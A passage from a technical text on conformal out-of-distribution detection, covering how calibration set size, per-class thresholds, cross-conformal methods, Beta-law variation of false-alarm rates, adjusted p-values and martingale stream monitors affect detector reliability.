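| 998 | top 49 of 999 | 4.9% |
| 999 | top 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |

With 19 to 38 calibration examples, the threshold is always the highest calibration score. That score tends to rise as examples are added, so false alarms become rarer. With 39 examples, the threshold drops to the second-highest score, and the false-alarm rate returns to 5%.

When the detector raises fewer false alarms, it also misses more OOD inputs. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, with OOD scores shifted up by 2, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate catches 64% of OOD inputs, while one with a 2.6% rate catches only 52%.

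The rate equals the target exactly when (n+1)α is a whole number, so the sizes that work are n = j/α − 1, where j is a positive whole number. For α = 0.05 they are 19, 39, 59 and so on, and for α = 0.01 they are 99, 199, 299 and so on. Sizes such as 99 and 199 work for every whole-number percentage target. Someone with 45 calibration examples and a 5% target could use 39 of them and move the other six to the training set, provided the choice of six does not depend on their scores.

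Vovk's smoothed p-values, also called randomised p-values, remove the steps altogether. Let a be the number of calibration scores strictly above the new score and b the number equal to it, and draw a fresh random number U between 0 and 1 for each new input. The randomised p-value is

p = (a + U(1 + b)) / (n + 1).

Without ties, an input with rank j from the top gets a p-value drawn uniformly between (j−1)/(n+1) and j/(n+1). Over all ranks, the p-values of normal inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, so the false alarm rate is exactly α for any n. With 38 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the detector always flags an input that ranks first and has a 95% chance of flagging one that ranks second. With 18 examples, it has a 95% chance of flagging an input that ranks first, so the false alarm rate is 0.95/19, or 5%.

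Randomisation removes the floor on the p-value without adding any evidence. With no calibration examples at all, the formula reduces to p = U, and the detector flags a random 5% of inputs whether or not they are OOD. Randomisation also means that the same input can be flagged on one run and not on the next, which is hard to explain to an operator. If the set is one or two examples short of a convenient size, it is usually better to find those examples than to randomise.

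### Separate thresholds for classes and conditions

A single threshold can be much less reliable for some kinds of normal input than for others. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) calibrated a label predictor on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was 89.8% overall, but the prediction set contained the true label for only 50.8% of water jugs, compared with 99.2% of flamingos.

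The usual remedy is to divide the calibration set into groups and give each group its own threshold. The rank argument and the guarantee then hold within each group, but each group needs at least 1/α − 1 examples. The groups can be based on anything known when the input arrives, such as the time of day, the camera, or the class that the classifier predicts. Combining these attributes multiplies the number of groups. With 100 classes, day and night, and wet and dry weather, there are 400 groups, which together need at least 7,600 examples at α = 0.05.

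The true class of a new input is unknown, so a detector with a threshold for each true class has to use the empty-set rule. As Ding and colleagues point out, a class with too few calibration examples has an infinite threshold, so its label enters every prediction set. No set can then be empty, and the detector can't flag anything. At α = 0.05, this happens if one class has only 18 examples, even if the other 99 classes have thousands each. Grouping by predicted class limits the problem to inputs that the classifier assigns to the class with too few examples.

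Suppose a developer has 100 classes and 1,000 calibration examples, ten from each class. The table compares three ways to group the examples, assuming that the predicted class determines each example's group.

| Grouping | Examples per group | Smallest p-value | False alarm rate at α = 5% | At α = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 1,000 | 0.001 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Ten groups of ten classes | 100 | 0.0099 | 5.0% | 0% |
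| Every class separately | 10 | 0.091 | 0% | 0% |

Separate thresholds for all 100 classes would need 1,900 examples at α = 0.05 and 9,900 at α = 0.01, assuming the examples are split exactly equally. If the classes are equally common and the developer draws 1,900 examples at random, about 47 classes will have fewer than 19. The developer would need about 3,700 random examples for a 95% chance that every class reaches 19. If one class makes up only 1 in 10,000 normal inputs, collecting 19 examples of it means going through about 190,000 inputs.

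Just above the minimum, thresholds are finite but often very high. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes that per-class calibration can give large, uninformative prediction sets for classes with few examples. Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that pools similar classes:

1. Split the calibration data into one part for grouping and another for setting thresholds.
2. Summarise each class in the first part by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
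3. Group classes with similar summaries, using a standard clustering algorithm that gives more weight to classes with more data.
4. Compute one threshold per group from the second part. Classes too small to place get the threshold computed from all classes together.

Across four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes, this typically gave more even coverage than a single threshold or a separate one for each class. But the guarantee is weaker than with separate thresholds, because it holds exactly for each group and only approximately for each class within a group. How close the approximation is depends on how similar the classes' score distributions are. The smallest classes, which may most need protection, get no guarantee of their own.

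### Dividing examples between training and calibration

The model cannot learn from examples set aside for calibration. Bellotti and Fang (2024), in *Investigating Data Usage for Inductive Conformal Predictors*, varied how many examples they set aside in a label-prediction task. A neural network used features such as elevation, slope and soil to predict which of seven kinds of tree dominated each small patch of forest. They kept 5,329 examples for testing and divided the other 13,900 between training and calibration, with 200 random splits for each setting.

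Average coverage stayed close to the target at every split. With fewer than about 2,000 calibration examples, coverage varied more from run to run, and with fewer than about 1,000, the size of the prediction sets became unstable as well. More training data made the sets smaller, up to 6,000 to 8,000 training examples at low confidence levels and about 12,000 at high ones. Bellotti and Fang conclude that a fairly small calibration set, such as 2,000 of the 13,900 examples, can be the best choice.

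Coverage should vary with n in a similar way on other problems, because that variation follows largely from the ranks. The amount of training data a model needs may differ more, since it depends on the task and the model, and this experiment used only one of each.

They also tested the shortcut of putting some examples in both the training and calibration sets. With 2,000 examples in total, sharing 250 pushed coverage below the target. In an OOD detector, the same mistake would lower the threshold and cause extra false alarms. When both sets were much larger, sharing 250 examples did no visible harm, but that was also too few to improve the predictions.

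At a confidence level of 99%, the shortfall appeared only with more than 750 shared examples, and Bellotti and Fang suggest that high confidence levels may be more robust to overlap. This is a doubtful guide for detectors because the shortfall was measured in percentage points. At α = 0.01, a shortfall of one point means twice as many false alarms as intended.

No single ratio of training to calibration examples is always best. In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) derived the split that gives the shortest intervals for models that predict a number with an interval around it. This split depends on the learning algorithm and is not generally half and half. They also describe how to estimate the best ratio by trying splits on subsamples of the data.

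An OOD detector is harder to tune this way. A developer can measure the length of an interval with normal data alone, but needs OOD examples to measure the detection rate, and these may not exist or may not resemble those that arrive later. The developer can reasonably choose n first, based on the target rate, the number of groups and the acceptable variation, and train on the remaining examples. If the model is already trained on other data, all the new normal examples can go into calibration.

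### Detectors without a fixed split

When normal examples are scarce, fitting several models on different portions of the data avoids having to reserve some examples for calibration alone. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) describes several ways to do this. Let N be the total number of normal examples.

- A leave-one-out detector, also called a jackknife, fits N models, each on all the examples but one, and scores the missing example with each model.
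- A cross-conformal detector divides the examples into, say, ten parts. It fits ten models, each on nine parts, and scores the remaining part.
- A bootstrap detector draws many samples from the data with replacement and fits a model to each. On average, a sample misses about 37% of the examples, and the detector scores each example with the models that missed it.

All three produce N calibration scores, so the smallest possible p-value drops to 1/(N+1). With 30 normal examples, an even split leaves 15 for calibration, which is too few to flag any input at a 5% target. A leave-one-out detector gets 30 scores from the same examples, so it can flag inputs at that target.

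For new inputs, the basic version of each method fits one more model to all N examples. The "plus" version keeps the earlier models. It compares the new input with each calibration example under a model trained without that example, so the same function scores both. The amount of computation differs greatly. The table assumes N = 1,000, ten parts and 100 bootstrap samples.

| Method | Model fits, basic / plus | Models run per new input, basic / plus |
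|---|---|---|
| Single split | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 / 1,000 | 1 / 1,000 |
| Cross-conformal | 11 / 10 | 1 / 10 |
| Bootstrap | 101 / 100 | 1 / 100 |

Both versions lose the exact false alarm guarantee. The rank argument requires the new input to be treated the same way as the calibration examples, but here the calibration examples help train the models that score one another, and the new input doesn't help train any model. Hennhöfer and Preisach call the resulting p-values heuristic approximations. The basic version also compares scores from different models, which works only if leaving out a few examples barely changes the model.

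Their experiments used isolation forests and test batches in which 10% of the inputs were anomalies, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The table shows the percentage of anomalies detected by the single split and by the basic versions of two alternatives. They fitted the leave-one-out detector only on small and medium datasets because it requires so much computation.

| Dataset | Single split | Cross-conformal | Leave-one-out |
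|---|---|---|---|
| WBC (small) | 31.5 | 66.6 | 75.6 |
| Ionosphere (small) | 4.6 | 8.9 | 15.2 |
| Breast (small) | 78.7 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| Cardio (small) | 28.5 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Musk (medium) | 25.9 | 24.9 | 18.5 |
| Fraud (large) | 66.6 | 67.7 | not run |
| Shuttle (large) | 98.1 | 98.1 | not run |

The average false discovery rate stayed below 20% for every method. The gains were largest on some of the small datasets, where a split leaves few calibration scores, and were almost zero on the large ones. On Musk the alternatives did worse. In later experiments with three kinds of detector and a 10% target, the alternatives again tended to detect more. But the missing proof matters in practice, because the basic bootstrap version exceeded its target on Musk with one of the detectors, and Hennhöfer and Preisach warn that such violations are rare but can be large.

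Full conformal detection, the version Laxhammar and Falkman used first, keeps the guarantee but has to fit models again when new inputs arrive. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) reduces this computation by handling m new inputs as a batch. The version that needs the least computation fits one model to the normal examples and the new inputs together, without labels to distinguish them, and then ranks each new input against all N normal examples.

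This one model may learn to treat the OOD inputs in the batch as ordinary. Lee and colleagues therefore also describe versions that fit a separate model for each new input, score every example with a model that was not trained on it, or do both. With 150 normal examples and 200 new inputs, these versions need 200, 350 and 30,400 fits respectively, instead of 1.

In all these versions, each normal input's p-value remains valid on its own. The standard procedure for limiting the false discovery rate also keeps its guarantee when the whole batch shares one model, but can lose it when each input has its own model, as Lee and colleagues show with a counterexample. They restore the guarantee by replacing p-values with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 for normal inputs.

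In simulations with 150 normal examples in 50 dimensions, the one-model method and its leave-one-out variant detected more outliers at every signal strength tested than detectors that trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the examples and calibrated on the rest. Lee and colleagues also tested their method on detecting malicious prompts for language models, using 2,000 harmless prompts as the normal data and batches of 80 harmless and 20 malicious prompts. For each new prompt, the method chose and combined three of 12 candidate scoring models. It generally detected more malicious prompts than split detectors did, even when the split detectors used the candidate that turned out best in hindsight. Part of the advantage comes from seeing the whole batch, which a detector that must respond to each prompt immediately cannot do.

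### The options in nonconform

The Python package nonconform implements many of these methods. In version 1.0.2, which Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, the user separately chooses how to obtain calibration scores and how to turn them into p-values.

`Split` makes a single split. It is also the only option that can calibrate an already trained model, by calling `.calibrate()` on fresh normal data. `CrossValidation` gives the cross-conformal detector, `CrossValidation.jackknife` the leave-one-out detector, and `JackknifeBootstrap` the bootstrap detector. For these three, the `single_model` mode uses one final model for new inputs, while `plus` keeps all the earlier models. In `plus` mode, the package combines these models' scores for a new input into one score, which differs slightly from the pair-by-pair comparison described above.

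`Empirical`, the default, computes p-values from the ranks. `ConditionalEmpirical` makes these p-values more conservative to give a calibration-conditional guarantee. `Probabilistic` fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and uses the area under its upper tail as the p-value. This removes the floor, because the area can be arbitrarily small, and it distinguishes an input that scores just above the highest calibration score from one that scores far above it.

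However, Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that `Probabilistic` is not a conformal method and has no finite-sample guarantee. Nineteen calibration scores contain almost no information on how often a normal input would score ten times higher than all of them, so the p-value there comes from the shape of the fitted curve. If real scores have a heavier tail than the curve, the detector will raise more false alarms than the user asked for.

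## How far one detector's false alarm rate can stray from its target

Even with the marginal guarantee, one detector's false alarm rate may be well above the target, and nobody can observe that rate directly. But its distribution depends only on n and α, so a developer can calculate the risk before collecting any data.

### The Beta law

Suppose the calibration examples are independent draws from the distribution of normal inputs and no two scores tie. The detector flags an input if its score ranks in the top ℓ = ⌊(n+1)α⌋, so the threshold is the ℓ-th highest calibration score.

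Each calibration example has some share of all normal inputs that would score higher than it does. A normal input has a 5% chance of scoring in the top 5%, a 30% chance of scoring in the top 30%, and so on, so the shares for the n calibration examples are n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. Higher scores have smaller shares, so the ℓ-th highest score has the ℓ-th smallest share. That score sets the threshold, so its share is the detector's false alarm rate R. R is therefore the ℓ-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers.

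R exceeds some value r when at most ℓ−1 of the n numbers fall below r. Each number does so with probability r, which gives a binomial sum:

P(R > r) = Σ C(n, j) r^j (1−r)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, ℓ−1.

These are the tail probabilities of the Beta(ℓ, n+1−ℓ) distribution. Vovk proved the result for inductive conformal predictors and traced it to work on tolerance regions from the 1940s. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) started from it in their study of outlier detection, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

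The detector's false alarm rate has mean ℓ/(n+1), the average rate derived earlier. Its standard deviation is close to √(α(1−α)/n), so for small α the typical error relative to the target is about 1/√(nα). Here nα is roughly the number of calibration scores beyond the threshold. With 100 such scores, the rate typically misses the target by about a tenth of the target's value, and with 10 by about a third. A target ten times lower requires ten times as many calibration examples for the same relative precision.

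| Target α | n | Mean rate | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9.9% | 3.0 points | 15.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.9 points | 11.6% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.3 points | 10.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99% | 0.98 points | 2.95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.00% | 0.31 points | 1.57% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.00% | 0.10 points | 1.17% |

One detector in 20 has a false alarm rate above the value in the last column. With 1,000 calibration examples, that value exceeds the target by about a sixth when the target is 10% and by more than half when it is 1%.

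The false alarm rate R can stray furthest from its target with the smallest usable calibration sets. With n = 99 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and R exceeds r only if none of the 99 examples scores in the top share r, which has probability (1−r)^99. For r = 0.02 this is 13.5%, so more than one detector in eight raises over twice as many false alarms as intended. About 37% of detectors exceed the 1% target, and half have a rate below 0.7%.

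*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), which uses a conformal test to decide when a controller is in unfamiliar conditions, reports rates in this way. Its example is a test calibrated for a 10% error rate, with a 90% chance that the actual rate is at or below 12%. The paper also states that ten calibration examples are enough for a test with a 10% error rate. The error rate would be roughly 10% on average, but about one in nine such tests would have a rate above 20%.

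### Does the law hold in practice?

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the law on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the collection into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, set α = 0.1, and measured the false alarm rate of the detector calibrated on each set, using the remaining 520,000 or so images. The law predicts that about 95% of the rates will lie between 9.4% and 10.6%. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 measured rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones. All the images came from one collection, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not test whether inputs in use will resemble the calibration set.

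Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, ran a similar check on simulated data, with 100 calibration sets at each size from 1 to 500. With 10,000 test examples per run, 89.3% of the measured coverages fell inside a band that should contain 90% of them. With 500 test examples, only 81% did, because a finite test set adds its own random error, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes.

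In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated a language model trained to recognise phishing and spam, with a target false alarm rate of 1% on legitimate emails. The average rate was 0.6% at every calibration size, while the standard deviation fell from 0.6 points with 100 examples to 0.3 with 500, 0.2 with 1,000 and zero with 2,000. But they drew every set from the same pool of 2,000 emails, so the larger sets overlapped heavily and only one set of 2,000 was possible. For independent sets of that size, the Beta law gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, which is reasonable if the operator can accept a 5% chance, with 1,000, that the true rate is above 1.57%.

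The Beta distribution requires independent examples, whereas the rank argument required only exchangeable ones. Suppose a developer photographs 100 scenes ten times each, with almost no change between shots. The threshold from these 1,000 photographs varies about as much as one based on 100 independent examples, so entering n = 1,000 into the formula underestimates the risk. The rate also no longer follows the Beta distribution when the new inputs come from a different distribution than the calibration examples, though *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses it as the benchmark for measuring how much has changed.

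With the ordinary p-value, tied scores can only make high false alarm rates less likely, so the binomial sum remains a valid upper bound. The bound can fail with randomised p-values. Vovk gives the example of a score that is always zero, combined with a single random number that the detector reuses for every input. The detector flags every input with probability α and otherwise flags none. Its false alarm rate therefore averages α over draws of that number, but is either 0 or 1 for any one draw.

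No equally general law covers the full version of conformal prediction. When Vovk compared the two versions on handwritten digits, their error rates varied about as much from split to split. The inductive version had 999 calibration examples and the full one had 999 training examples. Over 100 random splits at a 5% target, the standard deviation of the measured error rate was 0.95 percentage points for the inductive version and 0.96 for the full one. At a 1% target, the figures were 0.43 and 0.42.

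### How the variation affects detection

The same law gives the probability that a detector will catch a particular OOD input. Let q be the share of normal inputs that score at least as high as this input. The input's score lies above the threshold exactly when q is smaller than the detector's false alarm rate, so the probability of a flag is P(R > q), taken over the draw of the calibration set. At α = 0.05:

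| Share q of normal inputs that score as high | n = 19 | n = 199 | n = 1,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 46% | 72% | 98.5% |
| 6% | 31% | 24% | 2.5% |

All three calibration sizes give an average false alarm rate of exactly 5%. An ideal detector would always flag the inputs in the first two rows and never flag the input in the third. With 1,999 calibration examples, the detector comes close to this. With 19, the chance that it flags the input in the second row is little better than 50%, and the outcome is fixed when the developer draws the calibration set. If the resulting threshold is too high, the detector will miss that kind of OOD input every time it appears.

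A larger calibration set can make some OOD inputs harder to catch. In the third row, the probability of a flag falls as n grows, because the 19-example detector caught such inputs only when its threshold was too low. More examples tend to bring the threshold closer to its intended value, which helps the detector catch inputs that score above that value.

For a whole population of OOD inputs, the average effect is smaller. In the earlier bell-curve example, with OOD scores shifted up by 2 and α = 0.05, a very large calibration set gives a detection rate of 64%. With 19 calibration examples, the average over many detectors is about 56%, but the middle 90% of detectors range from 22% to 83%. This range narrows to between 53% and 72% with 199 examples, and to between 61% and 67% with 1,999. A published detection rate from one small calibration set may therefore depend heavily on which examples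 happened to be in the set.

If the score separates the two groups well, the variation hardly matters. In the email experiment, 100 calibration examples gave an average detection rate of 98.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and 1,000 examples raised the average only to 99.5%.

### Guaranteeing the rate at one threshold

An operator who needs assurance about the detector in hand can use a stricter threshold. Instead of the ℓ-th highest calibration score, take the j-th highest, with j small enough that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most δ. By the formula above, the condition is

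Σ C(n, i) α^i (1−α)^(n−i) ≤ δ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, j−1.

The best choice is the largest j that satisfies the condition. With j = 1, the condition reduces to (1−α)^n ≤ δ, which requires n ≥ 299 for α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 299 calibration examples and the highest score as the threshold, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%. By Vovk's theorem, the condition is sufficient for any distribution. It is also necessary when the scores are continuous, so a better analysis of the same threshold cannot reduce the number of examples required.

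The table compares these sizes with the smallest n that makes a flag possible at all.

| Limit on the rate | Smallest n for any flag | 95% confidence, highest score | Second highest | Third highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 examples. Statisticians have used such sample sizes for decades to set tolerance limits, bounds that contain a given share of a population with a given confidence. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) computes the calibration size from the inverse of the Beta distribution in the same way. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) applies the idea to image detectors by lowering the p-value cut-off until the Beta tail is small enough.

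The guarantee lowers the average false alarm rate and therefore the detection rate. With a 1% limit and 299 examples, the average false alarm rate is 1/300, or 0.33%. With 1,000 examples, the fifth-highest score is a strict enough threshold, and the average rises to 0.50%. With 10,000, the threshold is the 84th-highest score, and the average is 0.84%. In the bell-curve example, detectors with rates of exactly 0.33%, 0.50% and 0.84% catch 24%, 28% and 35% of OOD inputs. A detector exactly at 1% catches 37%, so the guarantee with 299 examples reduces detections by about a third.

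Vovk also gives simpler formulas, which need no binomial sum. One of them, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray, says that with probability at least 1−δ the rate is no more than

α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For α = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the Hoeffding bound gives 4.9%. A sharper formula in the same paper gives 2.4%, and the exact Beta calculation gives 1.57%. To guarantee a 1% limit, a developer would need about 15,000 examples with the Hoeffding bound but only 299 with the exact calculation. The simple formulas are useful in proofs, but any statistical package can evaluate the Beta distribution, so there is no reason to use them to choose the size of a calibration set.

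When a developer sets a separate threshold for each group, more groups mean a higher chance that at least one exceeds the intended false alarm rate. If each of 100 groups gets its own threshold from 99 examples at α = 0.01, about 13 or 14 of them will have more than double the intended rate. Even with 299 examples per group and the stricter rule, about one group in 20 may exceed 1%. To be 95% confident that all 100 groups stay within 1%, the developer can divide δ by 100, which raises the requirement to 757 examples per group.

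### Guaranteeing the rate at every threshold

The stricter rank gives a guarantee for only one limit, chosen in advance. Some users choose a cut-off only after seeing the scores, and methods that pick inputs from a batch use a different cut-off each time. Both cases require p-values that are reliable at every level at once. Bates and colleagues call a p-value calibration-conditionally valid if, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, a normal input's chance of getting a p-value of at most t is no more than t, for every t between 0 and 1.

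They build such p-values by enlarging the ordinary ones:

1. Take n independent uniform random numbers and sort them, so that U₁ is the smallest and Uₙ the largest.
2. Find bounds b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1−δ, every Uᵢ is at most bᵢ.
3. Replace the ordinary p-value i/(n+1) with bᵢ. A p-value of 1 stays 1.

This works for the same reason as the Beta law. For a given detector, the true probability that a normal input gets an ordinary p-value of at most i/(n+1) behaves like Uᵢ. If Uᵢ is at most bᵢ for every i, then each reported value bᵢ is at least as large as the probability it stands for. The bounds depend only on n and δ, so the same table works for every dataset and score.

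The remaining question is how to choose the bounds. The best-known option is a uniform band, which Bates and colleagues call DKWM after the inequality behind it. It adds the same amount to every p-value:

bᵢ = i/n + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), or 1 if that is smaller.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the added amount is 0.039. (Bates and colleagues print a lowest adjusted p-value of more than 0.1 for this case, but their formula gives 0.040.) This margin is understandable near the middle, where the 500th of 1,000 uniform numbers has a standard deviation of 0.016. But the smallest of the 1,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.001, so the margin there is nearly 40 times the standard deviation, and OOD detection depends entirely on the small p-values. With this band, 1,000 calibration examples can never produce a flag at α = 0.01. At least about 15,200 are needed.

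The Simes adjustment uses bounds that are tight for small p-values and gives up on large ones. With k = n/2 and m = n+1−i,

bᵢ = 1 − [δ × m(m−1)…(m−k+1) / (n(n−1)…(n−k+1))]^(1/k).

For the smallest p-value, the fraction equals 1 and the bound is 1 − δ^(2/n), or about 2 ln(1/δ)/n. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.0046, compared with an ordinary p-value of 0.001. For p-values above roughly one half, the product contains a zero, so the adjusted p-value is 1. This has no practical effect because nobody would flag those inputs anyway. At δ = 0.1, a flag at α = 0.01 becomes possible with 460 calibration examples, compared with 230 under the rule for a single threshold.

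The Simes bounds remain conservative even with more data. For a single test with k = n/2, Bates and colleagues prove that the adjusted detector behaves like an ordinary one with a target of at most about three quarters of α, however large n becomes. When α = 0.05, that target is at most about 3.75%.

Their asymptotic adjustment avoids this by giving each p-value a margin in proportion to its own variability:

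bᵢ = i/n + c × √(i(n−i)) / n^1.5, or 1 if that is smaller.

The term that c multiplies is approximately the standard deviation of Uᵢ. The number c depends on δ and grows very slowly with n. For δ = 0.1, it is about 3.0 with 1,000 examples and 3.2 with a million. The margin shrinks as n grows, so the adjusted p-values approach the ordinary ones. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large n, and for a finite n the probability of failure may exceed δ.

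For each p-value, the Monte Carlo adjustment takes the smaller of the Simes bound and an asymptotic bound, then tunes the asymptotic part by simulation. The simulation draws many sets of n uniform numbers, counts how often any number in a set crosses the combined bounds, and searches for the tightest bounds that fail with probability at most δ. Above one half, a straight line replaces the curve, which allows slightly tighter bounds where they matter. The calculation takes a few seconds for n = 10,000. The adjustment gives a finite-sample guarantee, up to simulation error, without the permanent loss of the Simes bounds.

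The table shows the formulas' results for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. The last two columns give the highest ordinary p-value that still leads to a flag.

| Method | Lowest possible p-value | 0.025 becomes | Flag at α = 0.05 | Flag at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Stricter rank, one threshold | – | – | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| Simes | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
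| Asymptotic | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| Uniform band (DKWM) | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.011 | none |

For a detector with one fixed α, the stricter rank is clearly the better choice. It gives the operator the needed assurance and loses fewer detections than the adjusted p-values, because it doesn't add protection at thresholds that nobody will use. The adjusted p-values are worth the extra lost detections when the cut-off may change, although in a batch that loss also depends on how many inputs qualify together.

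The same bounds apply to raw scores. For any threshold, a developer can calculate the share of calibration scores beyond it and use that share to get an upper limit on the true false alarm rate. With probability at least 1−δ, all these limits hold at once, so the developer can compare them before choosing a threshold. In an example from Bates and colleagues with an isolation forest and 1,000 calibration points, these limits give a threshold at which the false alarm rate is likely to be below 2.5%.

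Novello and colleagues applied the Simes adjustment to OOD scores on the house-number photographs, with 10,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1. For the calibration set they plotted, the ordinary p-values gave false alarm rates above the target at low target levels, while the adjusted p-values kept the rate at or below the target at every level.

### Recent proposals for small and reused calibration sets

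Two 2025 papers offer new ways to get a guarantee for one calibration set. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, write for engineers who replace slow simulations with fast machine learning models and have few examples for each region of, say, an aircraft's surface. They point out that with 100 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target, about 46% of predictors have true coverage below 90%, and about 10% fall below 86%.

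Their remedy is to choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then use the Beta distribution to find the lowest threshold that reaches that coverage with that confidence. With 100 calibration examples, a minimum of 90% and 95% confidence, the threshold moves from the tenth-highest calibration score to the fifth-highest. For a detector, this would keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%, with 95% confidence, by aiming for an average of about 5%.

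This is the same condition as in Vovk's theorem, so it gives the same thresholds. The paper's practical contribution is free software that works with common conformal prediction libraries, along with procedures for finding the guaranteed coverage of an existing predictor or the number of examples to collect. The printed equations for the threshold and the number of examples use the wrong tail of the distribution, so code that follows them literally would give 5% confidence instead of 95%. The formula for an existing predictor's guaranteed coverage is correct. The table of sample sizes still applies, although the paper presents the guarantee as useful for datasets of any size. With 20 examples, even using the highest score as the threshold gives only 88% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 10%.

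When a calibration set is reused, each new normal input still has at most a probability α of a false alarm, averaged over calibration sets, even if a thousand inputs came before it. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) therefore overstates the problem when it starts from the claim that the standard guarantee typically requires a fresh calibration set for every prediction. Reuse does make the errors dependent, because every input is compared with the same threshold, and the Beta law describes how large the shared error can be.

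Their method bounds the average score instead of using ranks. By Markov's inequality, a score that cannot be negative exceeds its true mean divided by α with probability at most α. The true mean is unknown, so they use the calibration mean plus a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 calibration images and a score of 1 minus the softmax score of the true label, the calibration mean was 0.158. A margin of 0.02 gives about 98% confidence that the true mean is at most 0.178. For an error rate of at most 20%, the threshold is 0.178/0.2, or 0.89.

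The classical rank rule does better on the same data. For the same limit and confidence, it would set the threshold at about the 940th-highest of the 5,000 scores. The paper does not give that score, but it cannot be above 0.84, because 940 scores above 0.84 would alone push the mean above 0.158. It is probably much lower, since the network classified 86% of test images correctly and most of its true-label scores must have been small.

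The looser threshold would severely limit OOD detection. A label stays in the prediction set if its softmax score is at least 0.11, and with ten classes the highest score is always at least 0.10. A detector that flags empty sets could therefore flag an image only if the network spread its probability almost evenly over all ten classes. None of the 5,000 test images got an empty set, although the permitted error rate was 20%.

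## Combining p-values over a stream of inputs

The guarantees so far limit false alarms per input, which is not enough for a monitor that receives inputs constantly. At 30 frames a second, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate wrongly flags about 18 frames a minute on an ordinary road. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require α = 1/108,000 and therefore at least 107,999 calibration frames. An hour of video contains that many, but the frames are too similar to count as separate examples. Such a strict detector would also miss steady rain that made every frame only moderately unusual. Monitors therefore combine p-values from many frames and raise an alarm when small ones accumulate.

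### A running bet against normality

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an early monitor of this kind for self-driving cars. It uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a probability distribution over short codes instead of a single code. For each frame, the monitor works as follows:

1. Draw several codes from the distribution, for example ten, and decode each into a reconstruction.
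2. Use the squared difference between the frame and each reconstruction as a nonconformity score, and compare it with the calibration scores to get ten p-values.
3. Combine the ten p-values into one number, M, which is large if many of them are small.
4. Add the logarithm of M to a running total, and raise an alarm when the total passes a set level.

M is the money a bettor holds after betting that the frame is not normal. The bettor starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by ε × p^(ε−1) for each p-value, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the factor averages exactly 1, so on normal inputs the bettor should neither gain nor lose on average. Mathematicians call a player's money in such a fair game a martingale. If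 the p-values are also independent, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality.

The best ε depends on how small the p-values of OOD inputs turn out to be, which nobody knows in advance. The monitor therefore averages the outcome over all values of ε:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε, with the product taken over the p-values.

Ten p-values of 0.5 reduce the money to about 0.2 units, while ten p-values of 0.01 increase it to about 180 million.

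The running total in step 4 follows a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

new total = max(0, old total + ln M − K).

The allowance K keeps the total near zero on normal inputs, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level H. One pair of settings in the paper is K = 6 and H = 156. With ten p-values of 0.01 in every frame, the total grows by about 13 per frame and passes 156 after 12 frames. If only one frame is like this, two ordinary frames are enough to bring the total back to zero.

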